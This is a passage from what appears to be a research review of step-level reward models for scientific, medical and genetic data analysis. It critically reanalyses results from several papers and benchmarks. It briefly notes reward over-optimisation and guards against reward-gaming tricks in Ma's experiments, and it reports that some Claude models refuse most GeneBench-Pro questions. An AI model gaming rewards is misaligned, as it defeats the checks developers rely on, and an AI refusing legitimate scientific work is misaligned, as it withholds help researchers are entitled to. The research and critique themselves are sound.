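Sci-PRM did better than the ORM on all four sets, but on BioProBench the ORM produced 90% as much improvement over the untrained model. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 69% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the gains on BioProBench and MSEarth could easily be due to chance.

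The 14-point gain on Mol-Instructions is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not extend to unfamiliar kinds of question, because both Sci-PRM and the policy trained on other questions from the same dataset. This overlap can't fully explain the gain, because the ORM trained on the same data. MSEarth questions were also in the training data, and the gain there was small.

The ORM's labels may matter more. The ORM was trained to predict whether a final answer exactly matched the reference. That works for multiple-choice questions, but some Mol-Instructions questions ask for an analysis of a protein, and two good analyses would rarely match word for word. If nearly every attempt was labeled wrong, the ORM had little to learn from.

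It is also unclear what the Mol-Instructions score of 54.62 measures. A note under one of the paper's tables gives another model's result as a Rouge-L score, which measures how much a text's wording overlaps with a reference text. If 54.62 is also a Rouge-L score, it isn't the share of correct answers, and the 24% isn't a reduction in errors.

Zhao and colleagues do not say how training combined the step scores, or whether a correct answer also contributed to the reward. On all three sets they tried, the policy scored lower with rewards from Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, than with rewards from the ORM, which was trained on scientific work.

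They also used Sci-PRM to choose among eight attempts by the untrained model.

| Test set | One attempt | Most common of eight answers | Sci-PRM's choice | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioProBench | 61.04 | 64.21 | 66.04 | 74.56 |
| MSEarth | 49.21 | 49.57 | 51.66 | 55.68 |
| ChemBench | 60.13 | 64.65 | 66.17 | 72.79 |
| Mol-Instructions | 37.53 | 42.14 | 44.22 | 56.68 |

Sci-PRM beat majority voting by about two percentage points on each set, a relative cut in the error rate of 4% to 5%. It closed between 35% and 48% of the accuracy gap between a single attempt and the best possible choice. The paper lists selection by an outcome reward model (ORM) as a baseline but gives no results for it, so this experiment does not show whether selecting by step scores works better than selecting by outcome scores.

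The Mol-Instructions results in the two tables seem odd together. After training, the policy scored 54.62 with a single attempt, almost as high as the best possible choice among eight attempts by the untrained model. Yet Sci-PRM's choice among those eight attempts scored only 44.22. A grader that is only modestly good at picking answers might still improve a policy a lot, because training adds up many small preferences. But the policy may also have learned something simpler, such as the style of answer that scores well on this dataset.

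### Grading tool calls without running them

Zhao and colleagues tested the grader on held-out steps, using reference labels they had produced with a mix of tool runs and rollouts. On steps with tool calls, Sci-PRM and Gemini-3-Flash had nearly equal F1 scores, at 0.562 and 0.559. About 27% of these steps were correct, so the share of wrong steps each grader caught can be calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

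| Grader | F1 | Correct tool steps passed | Wrong tool steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training as a grader | 0.496 | 88% | 38% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.534 | 64% | 72% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.559 | 81% | 59% |
| Sci-PRM | 0.562 | 67% | 73% |

Training nearly doubled the share of wrong steps that the 8-billion-parameter model caught, but it also led the model to reject a third of the correct ones. This is useful for a model cheap enough to run on thousands of attempts, even if it does not make Sci-PRM a better grader than Gemini-3-Flash. Only about half of the tool steps that Sci-PRM passed were correct.

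The earlier speed comparison uses only the tool steps from Mol-Instructions. On those steps, Sci-PRM had an accuracy of 0.76 without running the tools, while its base model had 0.86 with the tools and only 0.51 when it just read the code. Checking one tool step in each of eight attempts at 1,000 questions would take 26 days if the tools ran one after another, and less than two hours with Sci-PRM.

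Sci-PRM's accuracy of 0.76 is only one point higher than a grader would get by rejecting every step, because only a quarter of these steps were correct. Llama-3.2-11B scored 0.79 even though it passed only 24% of the correct steps. The model that ran the code scored 11 points higher than rejecting everything would. Sci-PRM does have some skill, since its F1 on these steps was 0.54 compared with Llama's 0.36, but the paper gives no F1 for the model that ran the code.

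In a separate test of citation checking, Sci-PRM rejected 88% of fabricated or mismatched citations but accepted only 54% of genuine ones. GPT-5-Mini rejected 87% and accepted 18%, respectively. A scientist who relied on either model would have to recheck many genuine citations, which takes time but does less harm than trusting an invented one.

The paper reports several figures inconsistently. It gives the size of the test set as 1,200 trajectories in one place and 1,500 in another, while the parts listed in the appendix add up to 1,300. The number of labelled steps is 86,314 in the text but 72,144 in a table. The accuracy when tools are run is 0.86 in the table but 0.81 in one sentence. These could all be editing errors, but they make the results harder to check.

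### A grader that inspects the data

Qiu and colleagues (April 2026) instead built a grader that runs code. They first tested three general PRMs on part of DABStep, a set of multi-step questions about data files. When ThinkPRM, one of the three, chose among 16 attempts, accuracy rose from 32.67% to 40.00%, but none of the three beat majority voting. As in the earlier examples, the PRMs tended to miss silent errors and penalise useful exploration.

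Their remedy is DataPRM, a 4-billion-parameter model that works much like the analyst it grades. It reads the analysis so far, its own judgments of earlier steps and the latest step. It can then write code to inspect the data, read the output and decide whether to investigate further. It can also ask a second model about an image or a long document, so it can catch errors like the map without its risk zone. Finally, it writes a reason and grades the step 0, 0.5 or 1.

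To train DataPRM, Qiu and colleagues collected scientific data files from GitHub and had Qwen3-235B, a large language model, attempt each question four times. They kept a question only if the answers were not all the same, since those attempts were more likely to include both good and bad steps. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, labelled the steps using example errors that people had checked. This produced more than 7,000 training examples without an answer key. In 100 spot checks, the labels agreed with human judgement 86% of the time, with a margin of error of about seven points.

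The main test was selecting among attempts by Qwen3-235B. The table also includes the 78 data analysis tasks from ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks.

| How the attempt was chosen | ScienceAgentBench, 16 attempts | DABStep, 4 attempts | DABStep, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23.1% | 34.7% | 38.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues' mathematics PRM, 7 billion parameters | 19.2% | 29.6% | 24.0% |
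| Zhang and colleagues' mathematics PRM, 72 billion parameters | 20.5% | 30.2% | 29.1% |
| GenPRM, 32 billion parameters | 20.5% | 32.7% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-235B grading its own attempts | 24.4% | 35.6% | 39.8% |
| DataPRM, 4 billion parameters | 25.6% | 37.1% | 40.9% |

The abstract reports improvements of 7.21% on ScienceAgentBench and 11.28% on DABStep, but DataPRM's gains over majority voting are only 2.6 and 2.9 points. On ScienceAgentBench, the gain amounts to 20 solved tasks instead of 18. The DABStep percentages fit a test of 450 tasks, where DataPRM solved 184 and majority voting solved 171. Qwen3-235B solved 179 by grading its own output, so DataPRM's main advantage over it is its smaller size.

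The 7-billion-parameter mathematics PRM did worse when choosing from 16 attempts than from four, and with 16 it did 14 points worse than majority voting. Having more attempts gave it more chances to score a wrong one highly. Step grading therefore cannot be assumed to transfer to new kinds of tasks. Mathematics PRMs did help with exam questions in chemistry and physics and with programming problems, but those tasks do not depend on the contents of an unfamiliar file.

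Letting DataPRM run code on the data improved its results only slightly, although Qiu and colleagues conclude that interaction with the data is critical. On DABStep with 16 attempts, a version that only reasoned in writing reached 38.9%, and a version that could also run code reached 39.8%, a difference of four tasks. The written-reasoning version beat every PRM from mathematics, so training on labelled data analyses seems to have mattered more than running code.

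Qiu and colleagues tried three ways of filtering their training data, and with 16 attempts, all three gave slightly lower accuracy than no filtering. In mathematics, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues got good results by discarding steps on which two labellers disagreed. Qiu and colleagues suggest that filtering removes unusual steps that the grader needs to be trained on. The differences in accuracy amount to four to seven tasks, so this finding is tentative.

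Checking a sample with DataPRM used about 21,500 tokens and took 25 seconds, or 3.3 seconds when many checks ran in parallel. This was slower than Sci-PRM but fast enough for training. In a separate experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on an equal mix of the outcome reward and DataPRM's average step score. The model reached 78.73% accuracy on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two other sets of data questions. Both accuracies were higher than with outcome rewards alone, though the outcome-only figures appear only in a chart. Training reward stopped rising after about 200 rounds with outcome rewards alone, but kept rising when step scores were included.

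### Rewarding valid statistical methods

A grader that can run code may still be unable to identify which statistical method suits the data. *SciencePRM* (Ma, 2026) tested whether rewarding valid methods works better than rewarding code that runs. It is a single-author student report from a Stanford course on reinforcement learning and has not been peer reviewed. It deserves attention because it changes only the reward and its tasks resemble the single-cell analysis described at the start.

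Ma trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on tasks that use two public datasets of gene activity. In some tasks, the model counts the cells that pass two quality filters. In others, it counts the genes whose activity differs between two groups, in either bulk samples or single cells. The right answer is the result of a fixed analysis of the data. All versions received a reward for the right final answer. One also received credit at each step for code that ran and used real data. Another received this credit plus credit for following six rules about method, such as normalising the counts before a test that requires it and correcting for the number of tests.

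The rules inspect the data in memory as well as the text of the code, so they can detect that a table still contains raw counts even if the model has written that it normalised them. Ma also tried to block obvious tricks. For example, a table must exceed a minimum size before it counts as normalised, so the model can't earn credit by creating a tiny one and ignoring it.

Another version replaced the rules with a learned grader, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a recipe similar to DataPRM's. For comparison, Ma trained a second grader on general data analysis with no biology. The table shows average success on 24 held-out tasks over three training runs. The last column shows the share of expert criteria that the finished model met, as judged by a language model, on BiomniBench, an independent set of biomedical analyses.

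| Reward in addition to the final answer | Start | End | Highest point | BiomniBench criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 38.9% | 55.6% | 25% |
| Code runs and uses the data | 22.2% | 20.8% | 50.0% | 45% |
| Same, plus rules for valid methods | 26.4% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 48% |
| Learned grader of valid methods | 15.3% | 36.1% | 52.8% | 52% |
| Learned general grader | 29.2% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 43% |

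At the end of training, the version trained with rules for valid methods succeeded on 33% of the test tasks, and the version trained with execution checks succeeded on 21%. This difference, Ma's main result, is only three tasks out of 24. All five versions started from the same model and answered the test tasks with its most probable output, so their starting scores should have been about equal, but they ranged from 12.5% to 29.2%. That gap is wider than the final one between these two versions. The version trained with execution checks also had the higher peak score.

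With the learned grader of valid methods, success peaked at 52.8% after 20 rounds in all three runs, close to the 55.6% for final answers alone. It then fell to 36.1% while training continued to favour higher step scores, which Ma interprets as over-optimisation of the grader. A developer could stop training early, but the peaks are probably too high because the same 24 tasks were used both to choose the best round and to measure success at that round.

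The learned general grader gave no readable score on 98% of steps, and the system counted each of these as zero, so the version using this grader trained almost entirely on final answers. It finished with the same success rate as the version using the learned grader of valid methods, and it met 43% of the BiomniBench criteria, compared with 25% for the version trained on final answers by design. Such a large gap between versions with nearly identical rewards suggests that much of the difference in BiomniBench scores comes from variation between runs, which weakens what Ma presents as the strongest evidence for process supervision.

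Outcome training had a usable signal in only 37 of its 60 rounds, because in the other 23 every attempt in the group earned the same reward. The versions with working step grades had a usable signal in every round, but outcome training still finished with the highest success rate.

The rate of invalid statistical steps was 2.7% after training on rules and 3.8% after training on final answers. These errors were counted using the same rules the model was trained to satisfy, so the lower rate does not establish that the analyses were sounder. An independent reader would have to check them.

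Ma's learned grader gave better results when it chose among eight attempts, raising success from 18% for a random choice to 46%, with a maximum possible of 67%. The gain was 48 percentage points for counting cells, but only 3 for comparing gene activity in single cells, the task that involves the most judgement. Ma did not compare the grader with majority voting, and the grader was trained on the same kinds of task as those in the test.

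### Medical reasoning and the value of expert labels

Rules such as Ma's cover only mistakes that someone has anticipated. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) instead retrieves relevant passages from clinical guidelines and the medical literature for each step of a medical answer, and the grader checks the step against them. If a model proposes a drug, for instance, the grader can check it against the guideline's recommendation instead of relying only on what it learned in training.

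Yun and colleagues tested this method on five sets of medical questions and two open-ended diagnostic tasks, and report gains of up to 13.50% over the base models. Combined with a policy called Meerkat, the grader brought an 8-billion-parameter model above 80% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, for the first time. The comparison with base models shows that the whole system helps, but it does not separate the effect of grading steps from that of having the guidelines. The method also needs a guideline to retrieve. Guidelines exist for many common medical decisions, but few exist for analysing a particular new dataset.

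In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), who are a different group from the ProcessBench team, measured how well graders find errors in medical reasoning. They started with correct solutions, had language models plant errors of 14 kinds, and had 86 physicians review the results. In one example, a solution includes an invented blood test result but still reaches the correct diagnosis. The test set has 13,000 solutions, half of them with errors, and 113,910 step labels. The main score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones.

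Of the 20 language models prompted to grade steps, GPT-5.4 did best, with 75.4%. An 8-billion-parameter PRM reached 86.6%, but it had the advantage of training on similar examples with the same kinds of planted error. The PRM still missed nearly half of the solutions that skipped a necessary earlier step and about a third of those that left out a safety check. Catching these errors requires noticing that something is missing from the text. Adding training examples of each kind raised the share the PRM caught by 7 percentage points for skipped steps and 20 for missing safety checks.

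*MedPRMBench* also measures how much expert review of the training labels helps. In otherwise matched training runs, physician-reviewed labels raised the share of wrong steps that the PRM found by 6.55 percentage points and reduced false alarms on correct solutions from 5.6% to 2.1%. No such comparison exists for Chan and colleagues' gene-knockdown labels, which no biologist checked. Expert review could help more there, because the errors in *MedPRMBench* were planted at known locations and the physicians only had to correct existing labels.

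A second physician independently marked a sample of 5,763 steps and agreed with the first on 84.7% of them. The team then accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, which led it to drop 1,600 of about 15,000 questions. This probably removed some careless corrections, but it may also have removed questions on which the physicians were right and the models were wrong.

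As in data analysis, PRMs trained on mathematics did poorly, missing most of the clinical errors. The medical PRM transferred better to mathematics, beating six of nine mathematics PRMs on ProcessBench without further training. One plausible reason is that medical solutions contain errors of logic as well as fact, while mathematics solutions contain no clinical material for a PRM to learn from.

### Error rates compared

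The table converts the main results to error rates, all of which count wrong final answers or failed tasks. They do not measure how often a correct answer relied on a wrong step, which Uesato and colleagues measured in mathematics. The Sci-PRM selection row gives the average across the four test sets.

| Task | Comparison | Error before | Error after | Who or what labelled the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
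| Laboratory protocols (BioProBench) | Training with ORM, then with Sci-PRM | 31.3% | 30.4% | Tool runs and rollouts |
| Earth science (MSEarth) | Same | 47.9% | 46.3% | Same |
| Chemistry (ChemBench) | Same | 34.8% | 31.1% | Same |
| Proteins and molecules (Mol-Instructions) | Same | 59.8%, if the score is accuracy | 45.4%, if the score is accuracy | Same |
| All four sets | Majority vote, then Sci-PRM, eight attempts | 44.9% | 43.0% | Same |
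| Scientific programming (ScienceAgentBench) | Majority vote, then DataPRM, 16 attempts | 76.9% | 74.4% | Language model, with 100 labels checked by people |
| Questions about data files (DABStep) | Same | 62.0% | 59.1% | Same |
| Gene-activity analysis (24 tasks) | Execution checks, then rules for valid methods | 79.2% | 66.7% | Rules that Ma wrote |
| Gene-activity analysis (24 tasks) | Final answers only, then rules for valid methods | 61.1% | 66.7% | Same |
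| Medical exam (MedQA) | Earlier models with 8 billion parameters, then Med-PRM with Meerkat | 20% or more | Under 20% | Language model with retrieved guidelines |

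## What limits step-level feedback in genetics

The answer to each of Ma's tasks is a count of cells or genes, and the answer to each of Chan and colleagues' questions is just yes or no. Many analyses in genetics are longer, and each choice affects later ones. Li and Ho built GeneBench-Pro, which OpenAI published in June 2026, to test language models on such analyses. Models still fail most of its problems, and the difficulties Li and Ho had in building it also make step labels hard to get.

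### GeneBench-Pro's design and scores

For each of the 129 problems, a model receives messy data files, a few sentences of background and a quantity to estimate, but no method. It might have to identify which protein a DNA variant acts through, or determine whether a pattern in the genome comes from natural selection or from a population's history. Li and Ho simulated all the data. The problems have a median of six decision points each, and an attempt passes only if every requested number is within a set tolerance of the reference answer.

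The table shows average pass rates at each model's best reasoning setting. Most models made ten attempts per problem, but GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 made five, so they had fewer chances to solve each problem at least once.

| Model | All 129 problems | 50 problems set aside for outside testing | Problems never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% | 3.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.9% | 4.7% | 67.4% |
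| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 4.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% | 16.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 31.5% | 18.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.1% | 6.0% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.0% | 4.8% | 67.4% |

If a problem requires six independent decisions, a pass rate of 28.7% corresponds to about 81% accuracy on each decision. If all problems were equally hard, all ten attempts would fail on about 3% of them, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten on 46%. The problems therefore differ greatly in difficulty, and on many of them the model probably repeats the same mistake across attempts.

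Several of the methods described earlier fail when no attempt is right. Majority voting and best-of-N selection have no correct answer to choose, GRPO gets no training signal from final answers alone, and rollouts mark even sound steps as wrong.

Newer models do somewhat better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 37.1% for Astra and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Li and Ho's paper gave Sol 28.7%, and OpenAI does not explain the difference. It could be due to chance, since the margin of error on the original score was about six percentage points, or to changes in the problems. OpenAI left out Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because they refuse most of the questions. When OpenAI announced the benchmark in *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), it thought that models might saturate it by the end of the year, which looks optimistic given Astra's score.

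OpenAI ran all of these tests itself. It planned to give the 50 problems in the table's third column to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and Li and Ho report that it has done so. But Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* does not list GeneBench-Pro, and no independent scores seem to be public. The 50 problems are harder than the rest for most models, so an independent result would probably be lower than the headline figures.

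Li and Ho do not say how OpenAI trained its models, so the rise from 4.9% to 28.7% is not evidence for or against step-level training. Much of the rise depends on how long the model reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 3.7% with reasoning turned off.

### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Li and Ho read selected runs by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to see where they diverged. In many failures, the model noticed a problem in the data, fixed that one spot, and continued with a method that the discovery should have ruled out. Li and Ho call this the gap between noticing and acting, and they think stronger models do better mainly because they act on what they find.

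One problem is to estimate how much a DNA variant changes the amount of a protein in the blood. The instrument measures six peptides, short pieces of the protein, in samples spread over several plates. The laboratory also measures reference samples, called bridges, so that an analyst can put the plates on a common scale. Both models found four bridge measurements that looked contaminated, discarded them, and used the others to correct for differences between plates.

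GPT-5.5 then averaged all six peptides and estimated the variant's effect from the average. GPT-5.6 Sol first checked how each peptide's measured level changed with the number of copies of the variant. Two disagreed with the other four, so it averaged only those four. A variant can cause such a disagreement by altering the peptide itself, so that the instrument no longer detects it even though the amount of protein is unchanged.

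Suppose each copy of the variant raises the protein level by 0.30 units. Four peptides show this correctly, but an artefact makes the other two fall by 0.30. The average of all six is (4 × 0.30 − 2 × 0.30)/6 = 0.10, a third of the true effect. The code runs normally, and 0.10 is a believable result.

The example fits Li and Ho's description less neatly than they suggest. GPT-5.5's summary shows that it noticed the contaminated bridges but not that it compared the peptides, so it may never have checked them. Lex Flagel of the genomics company Gencove, one of the benchmark's reviewers, similarly told OpenAI that most agents seemed to fail on discrepancies in the data, such as swapped ancestry labels, because they weren't cautious enough.

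Training needs to reward a model for running checks if it skips them, and for changing its plan if it runs them but ignores the results. Li and Ho do not report how common each failure is. They chose which runs to compare and relied on short summaries that the models wrote alongside their answers.

### Grading whether a finding changes the analysis

Each of GPT-5.5's steps looks fine on its own. It was right to discard the contaminated bridges and to correct for the plates. Averaging peptides is a common way to summarise a protein, and the final regression adjusted for age and sex. Averaging all six peptides was wrong only because two of them behaved differently in this dataset, and the same line of code would be correct in another dataset.

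A PRM can read the earlier steps, but to grade whether the model acted on a finding, it would need to track what the analysis has found so far and which later choices each finding affects. It would also need some way to tell whether a finding matters, because sometimes the right response to an oddity is to leave the analysis unchanged. The most direct test is to run the analysis with and without acting on the finding. In the peptide example, the estimate would move from 0.10 to 0.30.

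It is also hard to decide when a PRM should penalise a step. An analyst who averages all six peptides could still go back and drop two of them, so an immediate penalty might punish a sensible first attempt. But a penalty delayed until the final report can't be tied to a single bad step. A reasonable compromise would be to record the issue as unresolved when it first appears and lower the grade only if the analyst reports a result without dealing with it.

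Developers could test for this ability with pairs of analyses. Both would contain the same line averaging six peptides, but an earlier output would show the peptides agreeing in one analysis and disagreeing in the other. If a PRM gives the line the same score in both, its score doesn't take the earlier output into account.

The choice of reward also affects which steps training reinforces most. Suppose a policy detects the disagreement in half of its attempts and acts on it in a fifth of those. If it succeeds 60% of the time after acting and never otherwise, its chance of success is 6% at the start, 12% after detecting the disagreement and 60% after acting on it. A reward for correctness gives both steps full marks, while a reward for progress, like the one Setlur and colleagues used, gives 6 points for detecting and 48 for acting. The progress reward therefore puts more weight on acting,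 the step where the policy is weaker.

If the policy learns to act four times out of five, the same calculation gives 24 points for noticing and 12 for acting, so the emphasis shifts to finding more problems. This shift is desirable, but estimating progress this way requires a known answer.

### Several defensible methods

One geneticist might discard variants found in fewer than 1% of people, while another sets the cutoff at 2%. Both choices can be defensible, and Li and Ho point out that such disagreements accumulate over a long analysis. If a grader wrongly rejects 10% of sound choices, a perfect analyst would have only a 25% chance of finishing the longest problems, which have 13 decision points, without a bad grade.

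Li and Ho tried to remove this problem from GeneBench-Pro. They designed the data so that nearby cut-offs lead to the same graded result and evidence in the files rules out all but one of the approaches that look reasonable at first.

Even so, outside reviewers found that some problems had more than one good answer. One task was to estimate whether one trait causes another, using genetic variants as a natural experiment. A reviewer objected that the reference answer depended on "a particular pipeline not uniquely dictated by the prompt". Li and Ho then stated the exact quantity to estimate in the prompt. In another problem, Li and Ho had assigned each stretch of DNA to a single ancestral population. A reviewer noted that an analyst could reasonably weight each stretch by the probability of each ancestry, so Li and Ho changed the grading to allow this.

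Stating the estimand in a problem settles many disputes, but the problem then no longer tests or trains the model's ability to choose what to estimate. That choice is often the hardest part of an analysis.

Step labels make the difficulty worse. When only the final number is graded, any route to an answer within the tolerance is marked correct, including one that the problem's author never thought of. Step labels grade the route itself, so they should catch more bad reasoning than final-answer grades, but they will probably also reject more good reasoning in a field where experts disagree about method.

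### Unknown answers and slow confirmation

Using rollouts to label steps requires a known correct answer, which real genetic datasets rarely include. For example, studies can only estimate a variant's true effect on blood pressure. A developer could use a published estimate as the answer, but the labels would then reflect the choices and mistakes behind that estimate.

To build BioMysteryBench, Anthropic looked for questions about real data whose answers don't depend on anyone's interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, the benchmark has 99 questions, such as which organ a set of cells came from or which gene an experimenter had switched off. The answers come from records of the experiment or from other objective properties of the data. Each question's author also had to show that the signal was present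 in the data.

Claude Mythos Preview was right 82.6% of the time on the 76 questions that at least one of up to five experts solved, and 29.6% of the time on the 23 that no expert solved. In five attempts at each of these harder questions, it usually succeeded at most twice, and The Decoder describes these successes as lucky.

Questions of this kind would make rollouts possible on real, noisy data, but they would not cover most of what geneticists want to know. A laboratory has a record of which gene it switched off, but not of how strongly a variant affects disease or how old a mutation is. BioMysteryBench also scores only the final answer, so a model that reaches the right answer by luck gets full credit.

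A laboratory experiment or follow-up study can sometimes supply the missing answer, but often not soon enough to train a model. In the DRX1 carrier problem, the risk of an affected child was 0.00277, or about 1 in 360. A study of 10,000 pregnancies would be expected to find about 28 affected children, enough to estimate the risk to within a little under 40% either way, but recruiting that many couples would take years.

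An experiment that shows a gene is involved in a disease supports the analyst's conclusion, but it does not show whether she handled related samples properly. Laboratories also tend to follow up promising results, so if an analysis wrongly concludes that a gene has no effect, probably nobody will test it, and the bad steps behind that conclusion will never get a label.

### Errors that raise no warning

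Some of the most common silent errors in genetics involve ancestry. Suppose a study combines equal numbers of people from two populations. A variant with no effect on a disease makes up 20% of the gene copies in the first population and 60% in the second. The disease affects 5% of people in the first and 10% in the second, for unrelated reasons. In the combined data, the variant makes up 47% of gene copies among patients and 39% among everyone else. Using a standard test, researchers would find that each copy raises the odds of disease by about a third.

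An analyst can avoid this by comparing people within each population. That works only if the ancestry labels are right, so swapped labels like those Flagel mentioned can do a lot of damage. The software accepts the wrong labels, and the analyst can truthfully report that the analysis adjusted for ancestry.

Ignoring relatedness makes results look more certain than they are. If 1,000 samples are really 500 pairs of identical twins, they contain only as much information about a variant's frequency as 500 unrelated people. Treating them as 1,000 unrelated people makes the standard error too small by a factor of 1.4, which can turn a p-value of 0.16 into one of 0.05.

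Mismatched alleles can reverse a result. An *allele* is one of the versions of a DNA site, such as A or G. One study may report the effect of each extra A and another the effect of each extra G, so an effect of +0.10 in the first appears as −0.10 in the second. If an analyst merges them without checking, the two effects average to zero. Comparing the letters usually reveals the mismatch, but not if the two versions are A and T. Those letters pair with each other on the two strands of DNA, so a study that reads the opposite strand also reports A and T, but its A is the other study's T.

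Ali similarly argues in *PopGenLM Bench* that when a language model reads DNA and scores a variant, a technically valid score is not automatically biological evidence. An analyst first has to check the alleles, coordinates and reference sequence behind the score.

Because these errors are well known, developers could write checks for many of them, as Ma did for statistical methods. A program can estimate ancestry from the DNA instead of trusting the label, look for pairs of people who share too much DNA, and compare how common each allele is in two studies before merging them. An expert wouldn't need to read each attempt, but someone would still have to decide when each check applies. Removing relatives is sensible in a test of unrelated patients, but it would remove the data needed to study how parents affect their children.

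### What expert review found

Eleven external experts, from graduate students to professors, reviewed 84 candidate problems for GeneBench-Pro. They could see the data, the reference solution and a full report on how Li and Ho had designed each problem. The reviewers found serious faults in work that had already been through several rounds of checking, even though checking a solution this way should be easier than producing one.

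One fault was in a problem about *LD score regression*, a standard method for estimating how much of a trait comes from common genetic variants, or how far two traits share the same genetic causes. It uses the fact that neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. A variant's LD score measures how strongly it correlates with the variants around it, and variants with high scores pick up more of the trait's genetic signal. If a line fitted to each variant's test statistic against its LD score has slope *b*, then

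heritability = *b* × *M* / *N*,

where *M* is the number of variants and *N* is the number of people. With a slope of 0.02, a million variants and 50,000 people, the heritability is 0.4. If the code uses half a million for *M*, it returns 0.2, which looks just as plausible.

This problem asked for the genetic correlation between two traits. Its reviewer wrote that the reference solution was "not implementing actual LDSC" and had the "wrong M, OLS not WLS". "OLS not WLS" means that the code weighted every variant equally, while LDSC gives less weight to variants with noisier statistics. A wrong *M* cancels out of the correlation if the code uses it throughout, but the wrong weights do not. A model that used the standard method correctly could therefore have failed. Li and Ho corrected the code.

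Another reviewer found an error in the simulator itself, which affected the *polygenic index*, a score that adds up the small effects of many variants. A child inherits half of each parent's DNA, so the child's index should correlate at about 0.5 with each parent's, or higher if people tend to choose partners similar to themselves. In the simulated families, the correlation was only 0.38, which the reviewer traced to a faulty formula. Li and Ho rebuilt the simulator. The error matters because simulated data have a known answer only if the program that generates them is right.

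Li and Ho withdrew two of the 84 externally reviewed problems because of fatal flaws and kept the other 82. They give eight examples of what reviewers found but no total. Another 47 problems in the benchmark had no external review. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.1% on those and 25.7% on the reviewed ones. This is mildly reassuring, because scores on the unreviewed problems would probably be lower if many of their reference answers were wrong. However, Li and Ho did not choose the reviewed problems at random, and the margins of error are wide.

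A fault in a reference solution can do more harm in training than in a test. Like the wrong answer keys in operations research, it can lead to the same wrong label on every attempt that takes the correct step. Comparing several labellers, as Chan and colleagues did, would not help if they all use the same reference.

### What expert labels would cost

Li and Ho estimate that an expert would need 10 to 40 hours to solve a typical GeneBench-Pro problem without AI, at $100 to $200 an hour. That is $1,000 to $8,000 per problem. Solving 1,000 problems would cost $1 million to $8 million and take one person 5 to 20 years of full-time work, not including labelling the steps. With six decision points per problem, each decision would cost about $170 to $1,300.

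The lower figure may be too low. According to OpenAI, the reviewers estimated 20 to 40 hours per problem. At $200 an hour, the minimum for 1,000 problems would rise to $4 million. Neither estimate is based on timing people at work.

Labelling adds to this cost, though an expert who already has a worked solution can mark an attempt much faster than she could solve the problem. If marking an attempt takes an hour, marking eight attempts at each of 1,000 problems would cost another $0.8 million to $1.6 million and produce 8,000 labelled trajectories, about a tenth as many as in PRM800K. OpenAI puts the cost of generating an attempt with a model at several dollars, so nearly all of the expense is in finding out which steps are right.

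A smaller dataset might still be useful. Uesato and colleagues trained their PRM on only 1,560 labelled solutions, although it started from an ORM and the problems were school arithmetic. A large AI company could easily afford to have that many genetic analyses marked. At an hour each, the marking would cost $156,000 to $312,000, plus the cost of the solutions.

A shortage of people qualified to label steps may be a tighter limit than money. Alexander Strudwick Young, a human geneticist at UCLA who reviewed some of the problems, told OpenAI that a graduate student would have found them challenging without repeated feedback from an experienced supervisor. That feedback is a kind of process supervision, and a PRM would need labels from the same supervisors who give it.

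### Simulated problems and scores for each stage

Simulation is the most promising way to spread the cost. A program can generate many versions of the same problem with different numbers, so a policy can't memorise the answer.

It may even be possible to recover step labels from final answers. Suppose a problem has six decision points, each with one right option and one plausible wrong one. A program can calculate the result of each of the 2⁶ = 64 possible routes through the analysis. If all 64 results differ, we can infer the model's choices from its final answer. Li and Ho's checks cover only part of this, because they require wrong results to differ from the right answer but not from one another. With 13 decision points there would be 8,192 routes, and a model can always make a mistake that nobody listed.

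Li and Ho say that later versions of GeneBench-Pro may add scores for each stage, alongside the overall pass rate. These scores would be most useful on the 46% of problems that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved, because they could distinguish attempts that went wrong early from those that almost succeeded.

Whether these scores help models act on their findings would depend on how the scores are designed. If they gave credit for reporting that four bridges are contaminated, GPT-5.5 would earn full marks for that stage and learn nothing about the peptides. It would be better to score the quantity the model passes to the next stage, in this case each person's estimated protein level, because a model can't get that right if it describes a problem and then ignores it.

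Simulation still leaves out much of what makes real data difficult. Li and Ho acknowledge that they did not try to reproduce the documentation gaps, size or study-specific irregularities of real datasets. A real file may contain a column that nobody can explain, or samples that a technician measured twice without recording it. The right response may be to email the laboratory, which a model cannot do in GeneBench-Pro.

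If every dataset in such problems contains a planted fault, a policy trained on them may also learn to treat clean data as faulty and discard good samples. Developers can counter this by including versions in which the obvious analysis is correct. The requirement that each problem have only one defensible answer is harder to deal with, because a model trained on such problems gets no practice explaining why it chose one reasonable method over another or reporting how much the choice matters.

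### Learning from expert discussions

Experts also leave records of their reasoning when they help each other. In 2013, researchers at the Broad Institute started a public mailing list about CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. Scientists used the list for more than a decade to ask why experiments had failed and what to try next. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs*, Yin, Qu and colleagues (2025) turned this archive into Genome-Bench, a set of 3,332 multiple-choice questions. A language model extracted a question, an expert's answer and the relevant context from each thread, and a language model also wrote the wrong options.

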